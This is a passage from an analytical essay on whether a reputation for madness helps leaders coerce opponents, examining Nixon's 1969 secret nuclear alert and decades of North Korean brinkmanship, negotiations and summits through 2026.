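The navy had drafted a plan for those measures, DUCK HOOK, in July. It ran to about 50 pages and proposed using one, two or three aircraft carriers to mine Haiphong. Kissinger's staff decided that mining alone would not be enough, and by early October had added options for bombing cities and industry. A planning paper from mid-September also listed two nuclear options: hitting three passes between North Vietnam and Laos with "clean" weapons, presumably meaning low fallout, and cutting two railway lines to China. The National Security Archive suggests that this may have been the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper. Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, asked what else the United States would do once it had set such a precedent, and what it would do if the attacks failed.

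In *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*, a review of Burr and Kimball's book, the arms control specialist Michael Krepon (2015) points out that they offer no evidence that Nixon and Kissinger seriously meant to use nuclear weapons. The conventional attack was a more serious prospect, but Nixon called it off in October.

One reason was the antiwar movement, which had announced nationwide demonstrations for October 15 and mid-November. On September 29, Nixon told Kissinger by telephone that if he attacked in early November, anger might build until the second protest and produce "horrible results". He asked whether the attack could come before October 15 instead. Kissinger said yes, but warned that North Vietnam would think the Americans had tricked it. An early attack would have broken the assurance in the ultimatum.

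Laird made the military case against attacking. He was criticising PRUNING KNIFE, a parallel plan by officers in Saigon, but much of what he wrote applied to DUCK HOOK too. The United States might lose over 100 aircraft in five days and kill many civilians. The campaign would interrupt supplies only temporarily, because North Vietnam could draw on its reserves and keep importing overland. Damage to foreign ships could also lead to a confrontation with the Soviet Union.

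Nixon thus behaved like a sober leader, weighing losses and public opinion and then holding back. North Vietnam's leaders had no access to his telephone transcripts, but they could read about the demonstrations and see in November that the threatened attack had not come.

### The secret alert

Nixon replaced the attack with a signal. On October 9, Kissinger's assistant Alexander Haig telephoned the Pentagon to ask for a plan that would convince the Soviet Union that the United States was getting ready for "any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". The result was a worldwide alert of American forces, including nuclear ones, called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. The Joint Chiefs' first order for the test to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, was *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969). It called for actions "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening, starting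 with a halt to all training flights. Grounding bombers frees them for a higher state of alert, so Soviet observers might interpret a sudden halt in flights as preparation for war.

| Date in 1969 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 13 | Strategic Air Command halts training flights and puts more bombers on ground alert |
| October 15 | First nationwide antiwar demonstrations |
| October 18 | Bombers resume flying |
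| October 20 | Nixon meets Dobrynin; an American destroyer shadows a Soviet merchant ship |
| October 25 | Second halt to bomber flights |
| October 27 | GIANT LANCE, the flights of nuclear-armed bombers, begins |
| October 30 | The alert ends |
| November 1 | Nixon's deadline passes without an attack |

The navy moved aircraft carriers in the Atlantic and sent ships to the Gulf of Aden. In Asia, the destroyer *Orleck* followed the Soviet merchant ship *Svirsk* on its way to Haiphong while a small drone helicopter filmed the crew. Strategic Air Command left out its land-based missiles because they were always on high alert and bombers were more conspicuous. The Pentagon did not raise the formal alert level (DEFCON). In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, Wheeler (1969) proposed phasing in further actions through October 30 so that the signals to the Soviets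 would grow stronger.

The last and most dangerous of these was GIANT LANCE. From October 27 to October 30, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew over the Arctic. The historian Jeremi Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, describes a squadron of 18 that set out on the first morning. The pilots flew for 18 hours, and tankers refuelled the bombers in the air off the Canadian coast. When the State Department published the plan for these actions, it omitted that the bombers were to carry nuclear weapons.

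Kissinger's own expectations were modest and changed quickly. On the morning of October 20 he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that there was now a 30 percent chance of success. Eighty minutes later he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that it was 10 percent, adding, "It has no business succeeding, but it may."

### Nixon's meeting with Dobrynin

That afternoon Dobrynin came to the Oval Office. The American account of the conversation is the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, from the State Department's official history. Kissinger had advised that Nixon's basic purpose was to keep the Soviets worried about what he might do around November 1.

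Dobrynin brought a proposal that talks on limiting strategic arms begin on November 17, along with a complaint from Moscow about the state of U.S.-Soviet relations. The Soviet leaders had noticed American hints about "alternate" methods in Vietnam and took them as "a rather open threat" to North Vietnam and its allies in the South. They warned that a military solution was hopeless and extremely dangerous.

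Nixon handed Dobrynin a yellow pad, told him to take notes and talked for half an hour. He said that the Soviet Union would be stuck with him for another three years and three months, and that if it would not help end the war, the United States would find its own way to do so. He added that such measures would not be directed against the Soviet Union, and that if the war ended he might do something dramatic to improve relations.

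This speech was stern but ordinary, combining a threat with an assurance and the offer of a reward. Nixon did not act like a madman, and the alert does not appear in the American account. The alert was apparently meant to frighten the Soviet Union, but Nixon weakened whatever fear it was creating by telling Dobrynin that the Soviet Union was in no danger.

Haldeman (1969), in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, wrote that Kissinger came away from the meeting praising the president's "guts of a riverboat gambler" and convinced that Dobrynin, who had taken copious notes, was impressed. The notes are weak evidence of this, because Nixon had ordered Dobrynin to take them. Haldeman also sensed that Kissinger was disappointed, because he had hoped for a breakthrough and Dobrynin had brought nothing specific. In Krepon's account, Dobrynin, who had been ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis,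 correctly took Nixon's mixed messages for a bluff.

### What Moscow detected, understood and did

Soviet forces probably detected parts of the alert. The best evidence is a CIA memorandum of October 27, *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), which reviews the unusual military movements of the previous two weeks, though most of the details are still secret. The CIA thought that only one Soviet activity was clearly related to the alert, and even that might have been a response to particular American exercises or to tension in the Middle East. In one case now public, two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned around on October 21. The CIA thought they were reacting at least partly to three American ships near Somalia, where there had just been a coup, and not to a worldwide alert. It saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no sign of "acute concern".

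The CIA wrote the memorandum on the day GIANT LANCE began, so it cannot show how the Soviets responded to the bomber flights. A Defense Intelligence Agency report from the next day has been released, but most of its text is blacked out.

Accounts differ on what the Soviets noticed. According to a summary of the documents in History News Network's *Kissinger Memo from 1972*, the Soviets noticed the alert but were not "jarred" by it, and Krepon agrees. The National Security Archive is more cautious, because the memoirs of Dobrynin and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, give no sign that either man knew of the alert. These views are compatible if radar operators and naval commanders noticed separate American movements but the leadership never saw them as a single message. Dobrynin showed no knowledge of the alert when he met an American official a few days after it, according to the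 Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*.

There is even less evidence about what Moscow understood. The note that Dobrynin read out shows that Soviet leaders had understood the spoken threats about Vietnam, but no known Soviet document connects those threats with the bombers and ships. The Americans were unsure themselves. Laird's staff prepared questions for a meeting on October 20, and the first, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, was whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking up the tests.

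The design of the alert made it hard to understand. Nixon wanted to scare the Kremlin without scaring the American public or the NATO allies, whom he did not tell. He therefore could not issue a public ultimatum, which would have been the most obvious way to explain what the military movements meant. Krepon considers the two aims incompatible.

Moscow did not change its policy on Vietnam, Hanoi did not change its position in Paris, and the war went on until the agreement of January 1973. The arms talks opened in November, but this was not a concession on Vietnam. Kissinger had told Nixon beforehand to make clear that agreement on such talks would not make up for a lack of progress there.

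### Vietnam or China?

Historians disagree about what the alert was for. Burr and Kimball tie it to Vietnam, as does Scott Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). In their view, Nixon was signalling to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war.

The other explanation is that Nixon wanted the alert to deter a Soviet attack on China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their disputed border in March 1969, and American intelligence later reported that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Kissinger's memoirs do not mention the alert, except perhaps in a remark that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reported that the State Department's historians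 set out both explanations in 2011 and found no definitive evidence for either. Their caution deserves weight because their editor had used Kissinger's papers and telephone transcripts, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*, while Krepon notes that Burr and Kimball had no access to the Kissinger papers at the Library of Congress.

More evidence still supports the Vietnam explanation. In his request to the Pentagon, Haig named November 1, which was Nixon's deadline for Hanoi and had no known importance for the Chinese border. A White House plan for DUCK HOOK from that summer had already included a heightened nuclear alert. On October 17, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "signal-type activity" going on around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. More than 35 years later, Kissinger told Suri that "something had to be done" to back up American threats and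 push the Soviets for help in Vietnam. This evidence doesn't rule out a second motive, and Nixon may also have been glad to worry Moscow about China.

If the alert was about Vietnam, it was an attempt at compellence with a madman's threat, and it failed. If it was meant to deter a Soviet attack on China, the attack never came, but there is no evidence that the alert prevented it. Moscow and Beijing opened border talks on October 20, before most of the alert's more dramatic measures. Even if the alert did help prevent an attack, that would do little to support the madman theory, because a president who shows that he is not indifferent to an attack on China is making a conventional deterrent threat, which requires no reputation for madness.

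### Commanders who did not know why

Sagan and Suri conclude that the alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. Part of the danger was that Nixon did not control it closely. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, they describe the operation as "loosely coupled" to his orders. They found that officials and officers fought some orders and manipulated or ignored others. Commanders carried out some orders more vigorously than the White House intended because doing so suited their own organisations.

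The commanders also did not know the alert's purpose. Wheeler told them only that a higher authority wanted the test, and officers at Strategic Air Command could only guess that it had to do with Vietnam. Krepon writes that Wheeler himself soon learned the reasons. But on November 6, a week after the alert ended, Wheeler wrote to Laird that its success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown", and suggested that the two of them be told the objectives next time. Wheeler knew that he was supposed to demonstrate readiness to the Soviets, but he apparently did not know the political aim. Without knowing that aim, a commander can hardly judge whether an action is too provocative or whether a Soviet response means that the signal has worked.

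The alert also coincided with HIGH HEELS, an annual exercise in which senior officials and commanders rehearsed the procedures for nuclear war. Intelligence officers feared that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while watching real American forces go quiet and disperse, and one warned of "a hazardous situation". The exercise's messages could also delay real ones about Soviet reactions. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, and Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area. The CIA's memorandum confirms that the Soviets knew about HIGH HEELS.

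Raising readiness also increases the risk of accidents. Each time a B-52 refuelled during GIANT LANCE, a tanker full of jet fuel had to fly a few metres from an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Kissinger later told Suri that the operation was designed to be safe, and the bombers returned without a known accident.

The alert was badly designed as brinkmanship. Nixon created some real danger, but most of it came from things the Soviets could not see or did not recognise as a message, so he took the risk without gaining leverage.

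### The 1972 memorandum and the later use of force

Until 2015, the main evidence that Nixon had a madman strategy was Haldeman's memoir, and Kissinger told Suri that no such theory had ever been in operation. A document that Burr and Kimball helped bring to light makes that denial hard to accept. It records a 1972 conversation about giving presidents smaller nuclear options, in which Kissinger told Gardner Tucker, a Defense Department official, that no president would want to use the catastrophic options in the existing war plan. He then explained that Nixon's strategy in Vietnam and the Middle East had been to "push so many chips into the pot" that opponents would think "we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. History News Network also describes Kissinger rehearsing for Nixon how he would present himself to the Soviets as the reasonable man holding back a dangerous president.

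The memorandum settles what Nixon was trying to do far better than Haldeman's recollection does. It leaves open whether anyone was fooled.

Nixon's defenders can argue that the approach worked later. In 1972, after a major North Vietnamese offensive, he did mine Haiphong and step up the bombing. The Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow that May, and Hanoi signed an agreement the following January. According to *Puppet as Prince*, Nixon told a group of congressmen that strength means nothing "unless there is a will to use it" and that Moscow would not have respected him if he had arrived while South Vietnam was collapsing.

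Krepon accepts that the mining and bombing may have influenced Hanoi more than the nuclear hints did. But Nixon was now using force, which blocked a harbour and destroyed supplies whether or not anyone thought he was mad. His argument to the congressmen was about resolve, and any hawkish president could have made it. Burr and Kimball also contend that he aimed the final measures mainly at Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president, who was resisting the terms Kissinger had negotiated. Krepon finds their evidence reasonable.

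The terms of the 1973 agreement are another problem for the defence. They let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, although Nixon had demanded in 1969 that the troops leave. In August 1972 Kissinger told Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for "a year or two". Saigon fell in 1975. If the later use of force won anything, it won less than Nixon had sought with threats in 1969.

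### How much one case can prove

The 1969 attempt may have failed for reasons unrelated to whether madness is persuasive. The Soviets may have missed the signal, had too little influence over Hanoi, or preferred to let the United States keep losing soldiers. Nixon had also revealed that he could accept an eventual Communist victory, and he then let his deadline pass. Any one of these might have been enough to make the attempt fail, so it does not show that a leader whom opponents believed to be mad would also have failed.

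Nixon's attempt is stronger evidence against the idea that a leader can, at will, make others believe he would accept catastrophe. He had an enormous nuclear arsenal, a reputation as a fierce anti-Communist, and advisers willing to spread stories about his temper. But he also had to worry about voters, allies and his defence secretary, and he kept making choices that a reckless man would not have made. A dictator who cares less about such constraints, or a president willing to make threats in public, might be more convincing.

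Burr and Kimball worked without access to Russian, Chinese or Vietnamese archives. If a Soviet assessment from late 1969 turned up describing Nixon as unstable and dangerous, it would show that his act was convincing but weaken the madman theory, because he would have frightened Moscow and still got no help on Vietnam.

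## North Korean brinkmanship

Kim Il-sung, his son Kim Jong-il and his grandson Kim Jong Un, who have ruled North Korea in turn since 1948, have had few of the constraints that held Nixon back, and foreign leaders have openly doubted Kim Jong Un's sanity. The family has also obtained fuel, food, money and three meetings with an American president. If a reputation for madness ever helps a government bargain, it should have helped North Korea. But other governments had reason to bargain with North Korea whoever was in charge, because it had plutonium, artillery within range of Seoul and, from 2006, tested nuclear weapons.

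### The first crisis and the Agreed Framework

The first crisis began in February 1993, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea of storing undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Negotiations with North Korea* (2023), the talks that followed centred on trading inspections for an American guarantee not to attack, and possibly for help with civilian energy. In May 1994 North Korea raised the pressure by unloading spent fuel from its Yongbyon reactor, which gave it material from which it could extract plutonium for bombs. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2026) recounts that a North Korean official told a South Korean counterpart that year that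 Seoul would become a "sea of fire" in a war.

The Clinton administration considered attacking Yongbyon before former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and agreed on the outline of a deal with Kim Il-sung, who died the following month. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the reactors were built. It also promised formal assurances against nuclear attack and a move towards normal relations. Congress provided more than $400 million for energy assistance between 1995 and 2002. South Korea contributed about $1.5 billion and Japan about $500 million, mostly for the reactors.

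The freeze and the fuel oil deliveries both lasted about eight years, but North Korea never received the reactors. Workers poured the first concrete foundation in August 2002, and the consortium building the reactors shut down at the end of 2005.

Washington's reasons for making concessions had little to do with Kim's state of mind. Michael Mazarr argued in a 1995 analysis, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*, that strict enforcement of non-proliferation "would have risked war in Korea" and done too much harm to other American and allied interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls the episode "proliferation blackmail" and attributes the concessions to North Korea's threat to produce plutonium.

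Even a sane government could have made that threat credibly. Making plutonium risked an American attack, but it also gave North Korea a weapon it wanted, so the government might well have carried on. Its assurance that it would stop was also fairly credible, because inspectors and cameras could confirm that the reactor had shut down. But they could not rule out secret work elsewhere, and the agreement later collapsed as a result.

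North Korea similarly traded restraint in its missile programme for concessions. In August 1998 it fired a long-range missile over Japan, and in September 1999 it agreed to stop testing such missiles in return for a partial lifting of American sanctions and further talks. It kept to this until July 2006. It also announced that it would keep exporting missiles unless Washington compensated it for stopping. A government that makes such offers is assuring its opponent that concessions will secure restraint, and a generally unpredictable leader cannot give that assurance convincingly.

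### The second crisis and the first nuclear test

In October 2002 American diplomats presented North Korea with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, a second route to the bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and resumed plutonium production. China then convened the Six-Party Talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes in exchange for energy aid, security guarantees and normal relations.

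The same week, the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao, as a money-laundering concern, and the Macao authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean deposits. North Korea demanded that the dispute be resolved before it would make significant nuclear concessions. On October 9, 2006, it carried out its first nuclear test.

Within a week the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Yet in February 2007 the other governments promised more heavy fuel oil, and Washington agreed to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Washington also returned the $25 million. North Korea shut down its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and readmitted inspectors, but the parties could not agree on how to verify what it had declared, and the talks stalled in December 2008. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. After the Security Council condemned the launch,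 North Korea left the talks and expelled the monitors. It tested a second bomb in May. The Congressional Research Service (2010) found that no further energy aid had reached North Korea through the six-party process.

North Korea tested a bomb and then got its money back, so this episode looks more like a reward for recklessness than any of the others. But the test also proved that North Korea had something more valuable to give up. Seven other countries had openly tested nuclear weapons before it without anyone concluding that their leaders were mad. The Carnegie Endowment notes that by this time denuclearisation would have required larger concessions, and the Kim government was less willing to agree to it.

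### Two attacks in 2010

An explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010 and killed 46 sailors. A multinational team led by South Korea concluded that a North Korean submarine was responsible. In November, North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing two South Korean marines and two civilians.

These attacks are a better test of the madman theory than the nuclear crises, because North Korea showed it was ready to kill and had little to trade. No bargain over the disputed sea border followed. The Obama administration adopted a policy later called "strategic patience", insisting that North Korea change its behaviour towards the South before international talks could begin.

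Washington held secret talks with North Korea in 2011, after the 2010 attacks, and they led to the "Leap Day Deal" of February 29, 2012. Under the deal, North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States would provide an initial 240,000 tons of food. Within weeks North Korea announced a satellite launch, and the United States suspended the arrangement before sending any food. Harvey Simon, a former security analyst, suggests in *Kim Jong-un and the "Madman Theory" of Diplomacy* that North Korea needs occasional limited attacks to keep its threats credible. The 2010 attacks may have done that, but if so, North Korea gained no visible concession from the credibility.

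### "Fire and fury"

Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in December 2011 and tested weapons much more often. He carried out three nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017 and launched two intercontinental missiles in July 2017. He seems to have wanted the weapons more than any immediate concession, since in April 2018 he declared the programme a success and said further tests were unnecessary.

On August 8, 2017, the Washington Post reported a leaked intelligence assessment that North Korea could put nuclear warheads on missiles able to reach the United States. President Donald Trump said that further North Korean threats would be met with "fire and fury like the world has never seen". Van Jackson writes in *On the Brink* that no president since the Cold War had explicitly, publicly and repeatedly threatened war against a nuclear-armed adversary. The warning quickly failed as a deterrent. Literary Hub's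 *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again* notes that Kim Jong Un fired a missile over Japan on August 28 and tested his most powerful bomb on September 3, though it says Trump's pressure may have shaken him.

Several leaders questioned Kim Jong Un's rationality. *The Madman Myth* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) quotes South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, as calling his mental state "uncontrollable", but notes that other observers drew the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. In 2017 Trump told the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, that Kim "could be crazy". McManus recounts that H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser, said he would not "bet the farm, or a U.S. city" on Kim being rational enough to deter.

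McMaster's doubt that Kim could be deterred was a reason to consider attacking him rather than making concessions. If threats of retaliation cannot restrain a leader, the case for destroying his weapons before he uses them becomes stronger, which is the danger that Schelling's model of surprise attack describes. The Trump administration emphasised the option of a preventive strike more than its predecessors had, and began preparing for a conflict. James Mattis, the defence secretary, reportedly went several times to a chapel in Washington's National Cathedral to prepare himself for a war that might involve American nuclear weapons.

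Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, had a different fear and reached the opposite policy conclusion. He was worried about North Korea's guns, which would be just as dangerous under a sane commander. In August 2017 he said "they got us" and that there was "no military solution" until somebody could show him that ten million people in Seoul would not die in the first 30 minutes.

The Security Council also responded to Kim's tests with six resolutions in 2016 and 2017, which together banned more than three-quarters of North Korea's exports and many of its imports. *Brinkmanship Busts* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017), a chapter written before the "fire and fury" exchange, counts Kim among the leaders whose nuclear threats failed to coerce because their targets doubted them.

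### The Singapore and Hanoi summits

Kim changed course on January 1, 2018, when he accepted an invitation from Moon Jae-in, South Korea's new president, to take part in the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang. In March Moon's envoys reported that Kim would freeze nuclear and missile tests while talks continued, and Trump unexpectedly agreed to meet him.

Trump and Kim met in Singapore on June 12, the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. Kim promised to "work toward" the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, with no timetable or means of verification. Trump promised security guarantees, then announced that he was suspending military exercises with South Korea, which Kim had asked him to reduce or end. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, later wrote that Trump answered Kim's request by calling the exercises "provocative and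 a waste of time and money", and that he made the decision without consulting his advisers.

The second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement. Kim offered to close the facilities at Yongbyon that produced bomb material in exchange for relief from most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump refused, partly because North Korea had other, undisclosed enrichment sites. The two met again at the border in June 2019, but their talks broke down over how to dismantle the programme. Kim kept his weapons and gained prestige from the meetings, but the main sanctions remained.

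Trump and Kim both had reputations for wildness, so admirers of the madman theory can count the summits as a success for either man. According to McManus, Trump took credit in February 2019, saying that an approach others had called "crazy" had brought Kim to negotiate. The National Interest's *Trump Is Using the Madman Theory in North Korea Policy* argued that Kim began his peace offensive at least partly because he feared Trump might start a war. McManus instead credits Kim with using his own unpredictability to win a meeting that raised his standing.

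The timing doesn't fit either claim well. Kim answered Trump's most famous threat with more tests and waited almost five months before turning to diplomacy. By then sanctions were hurting North Korea, Moon had spent months trying to engage him, and he may have felt secure enough to negotiate because his missiles worked. The Congressional Research Service lists all three as possible motives, alongside fear of an American strike. Fear may have led Kim to suspend his tests, but he soon said he no longer needed them.

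Trump agreed to the meeting after Kim had become conciliatory, not when Kim looked most dangerous. The crisis of 2017 probably still mattered, because it made a meeting look like a way to avoid war, but avoiding war would have been attractive even if everyone had thought Kim was calculating carefully. Trump also disliked paying for the exercises, so Kim may simply have asked for something that Trump was glad to give.

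### Where matters stand in 2026

Kim is in a stronger position than he was in Hanoi. i24NEWS's *North Korea* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts his arsenal at about 60 warheads, up from 20 to 30 in 2019. Trump tried to reach him through diplomatic channels in 2025 and got no reply. American officials then reportedly waited outside North Korea's mission in Manhattan to hand a letter to a passing diplomat. In November 2026 the two governments explored a meeting during Trump's trip to Asia, but Kim reportedly set terms that Washington could not accept.

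Kim wants the United States to recognise North Korea as a nuclear power and drop what he calls its hostile policy. The Trump administration has reportedly considered opening liaison offices and formally ending the Korean War, which stopped in 1953 with only an armistice. In exchange for limits on nuclear and missile tests, it might also stop explicitly demanding disarmament. *Trump could discuss 'tacit' NK nuke acceptance with Kim in possible summit* (2026), a Yonhap report carried by The Korea Times, cites a former American official, Anthony Ruggiero, as saying that Trump might offer tacit acceptance of the nuclear programme and an end to the exercises with South Korea. Those exercises have largely resumed since their suspension in 2018.

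None of these offers has become an agreement. In August Trump told reporters he expected to see Kim by the end of the year, though CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026) noted that their earlier meetings had produced no results. By November 24 he was hinting that he and Kim might resume exchanging letters, according to The Korea Daily's *Trump Kim Jong Un letters* (2026).

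Kim is under little pressure to negotiate. Newsweek's *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (2026) describes the mutual defence treaty North Korea signed with Russia in 2024 and its growing trade with Russia and China. Victor Cha, a former American official, told the magazine that Russia was supplying food, energy and weapons technology. South Korea's government has moved away from putting denuclearisation first, although it joined Japan and the United States in restating that goal in early November.

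The Trump administration is considering larger political concessions than it made in Singapore. Trump calls Kim a friend and wants a diplomatic success after his party lost the midterm elections. Kim's bigger arsenal, his richer partners and Trump's eagerness for a deal are enough to explain Kim's stronger bargaining position, without any renewed fear that he is insane.

### Explaining North Korea's gains

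The belief that North Korea might do anything extended beyond a few officials. David Kang (2003), in *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War*, quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote in 1994 that Pyongyang had engaged in "more consistently reckless provocations than any other government". Denny Roy, a specialist in Asian security, published the article *North Korea and the "Madman" theory* (1994). Alexandre Mansourov (1994), in *North Korean Decision-Making Processes Regarding the Nuclear Issue*, asked during the crisis whether the country's behaviour was "strategic or erratic".

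Ellsberg's arithmetic makes this fear a plausible source of leverage. North Korea's early demands, such as a few hundred million dollars' worth of fuel oil, were trivial beside the cost of another Korean war, so even a small reduction in the chance of war could justify meeting them. But the same reasoning applies if the danger comes from a miscalculation between sane governments, which is ordinary brinkmanship.

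Most specialists who have studied the record closely think North Korea's brinkmanship is calculated. In *North Korea on the Edge*, a chapter of his book *Negotiating on the Edge*, Scott Snyder (2002) found a "consistent and all-too-predictable pattern". North Korean negotiators open with extreme demands and manufacture a crisis to control the agenda. They look for divisions among their opponents and often settle for much less than they first asked. Snyder traces the method partly to Kim Il-sung's years as a guerrilla, when unconventional tactics offered a weak force its best chance. He thinks North Korea can tolerate a crisis atmosphere better than the United States can. He adds that if either side looked "irrational" or "crazy", it was more likely to be Washington and Seoul, whose policies were inconsistent and poorly coordinated.

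In *North Korea's Military-Diplomatic Campaigns, 1966-2008* (2010), Narushige Michishita traces North Korea's military actions back to border assaults in the 1960s and finds that, over four decades, they were calculated to serve strategic aims. Writing after the second nuclear test, Roy also judged that North Korea was more likely trying to deter stronger enemies and gain leverage for payments and concessions than simply acting irrationally.

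This work is good evidence against the idea that North Korea's rulers were actually mad. It is weaker evidence against the madman theory, because a calculating government could have profited from a false reputation for madness. But Snyder also describes what American negotiators learned from experience, and people who can predict when the other side will shout, stall and settle are unlikely to make concessions out of fear that it might do anything. The calculation was also not always good, since Snyder found that brinkmanship often produced stalemate and worked against North Korea's own aims once it needed outside help to survive.

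North Korea's artillery near the border better explains why nobody attacked. Seoul's northern edge is about 30 kilometres from the demilitarised zone, and common estimates put the deaths from a bombardment in the hundreds of thousands. A threat to shell the city in response to an invasion is easy to believe because a government facing destruction has little to lose.

Nicholas Anderson and Daryl Press (2025), in *Lost Seoul?*, argue that North Korean artillery is far less dangerous to Seoul than most people think. Their model accounts for how quickly residents could take shelter and how quickly South Korean and American forces could destroy the guns. They estimate that about 2,600 civilians in Seoul would die in the case they consider most likely, an attack during a crisis in which both sides are already on alert, and about 4,600 in the worst case. Both figures exclude chemical weapons, the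 wounded and deaths in towns nearer the border. If Anderson and Press are right, North Korea has benefited for years from an exaggerated fear of its guns, which has nothing to do with whether anyone thinks its leaders are mad. Anderson and Press also estimate that striking the artillery first could cut deaths in Seoul to about 700, which gives South Korea and the United States a dangerous incentive to do so in a crisis.

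North Korea's artillery and, later, its nuclear weapons explain American restraint better than they explain American aid. A threat to retaliate if attacked does not by itself oblige anyone to send fuel oil. China fought for North Korea in 1950 and later helped it evade sanctions, which did a great deal to keep the Kims in power and let the country survive the punishment for its provocations. But China's help did not necessarily make Washington more generous. North Korea won the Agreed Framework soon after Soviet and Chinese economic support had collapsed.

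Donors gave North Korea some food and money voluntarily rather than under threat, at least by their own account. The Congressional Research Service's *Assistance to North Korea* (2009) reports more than $1.2 billion in American aid since 1995, about 60 percent of it food. A famine in the 1990s killed an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the population. Official American policy was to keep food aid separate from strategic interests, but many observers thought the Clinton administration used food to get North Korea to attend talks. South Korea secretly arranged the transfer of hundreds of millions of dollars to the North before the first summit between the two Koreas in 2000. President Kim Dae-jung of South Korea was pursuing a "sunshine policy" of largely unconditional engagement and wanted the meeting for his own reasons.

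### Whether seeming mad earned any of it

If frightening behaviour won concessions, North Korea should have won the most when it behaved most frighteningly. Lisa Collins's *25 Years of Negotiations and Provocations*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) project, counted North Korea's provocations, such as missile tests and armed attacks, and its official talks with the United States.

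| Period | Official negotiations | Provocations | Provocations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1990 – January 1993 | 7 | 7 | 2.3 |
| January 1993 – July 1994 | 19 | 3 | 2.0 |
| July 1994 – January 2001 | 109 | 24 | 3.7 |
| January 2001 – January 2009 | 64 | 27 | 3.4 |
| January 2009 – December 2011 | 3 | 17 | 5.8 |
| January 2012 – December 2016 | 2 | 63 | 12.6 |

The crisis that led to the Agreed Framework included only three counted provocations, all missile tests. North Korea's leverage came from its reactor. Under Kim Jong Un, provocations became more than three times as frequent as in the 1990s, while official talks almost stopped. The only deal of those years collapsed within weeks.

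Collins concludes that talks may restrain provocations, but provocations could instead have reduced talks, since Washington sometimes refused to talk because North Korea had misbehaved. Many of the meetings in the 1990s dealt with carrying out an existing agreement, so they are a poor measure of new concessions. Most of Kim Jong Un's provocations were missile launches, which any country developing missiles has to carry out. The counts therefore cannot prove that frightening behaviour makes concessions less likely, but they do make it hard to argue that it reliably wins them.

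Perceived madness did little, if anything, to win North Korea the reactors, the fuel oil and the return of the $25 million. In each case North Korea offered to limit a weapons programme that its opponents wanted stopped, and that offer would have been valuable from any government. Perceived madness is more likely to have helped bring about the 2018 meeting with Trump, because Kim's alarming reputation added to the tension of the previous year's crisis. But before the meeting, that reputation had also helped persuade American officials that they might need to attack him.

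## Comparisons across many leaders

North Korea's reactor, artillery and bombs make it hard to tell what the Kims' alarming reputation added. Nixon's pretence of madness broke down too early to show what a convincing one would have achieved. Comparing more leaders helps because they looked mad to different degrees and in different ways. McManus examined four leaders in detail, one for each type of perceived madness she identified. In a separate study, she used statistics to examine how leaders around the world fared over 25 years.

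For the case studies, she searched government papers and officials' private remarks for evidence of what opponents believed about each leader. She did not try to establish whether any of the four was really mad.

### Hitler and Khrushchev

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia inhabited by ethnic Germans. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, lamented that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man, "and he is half mad". Yet after meeting Hitler he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus explains the apparent contradiction by what the British meant by madness. They thought Hitler could calculate but cared so much about the Sudetenland that neither argument nor the losses a war would bring could move him. Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler would lead to war.

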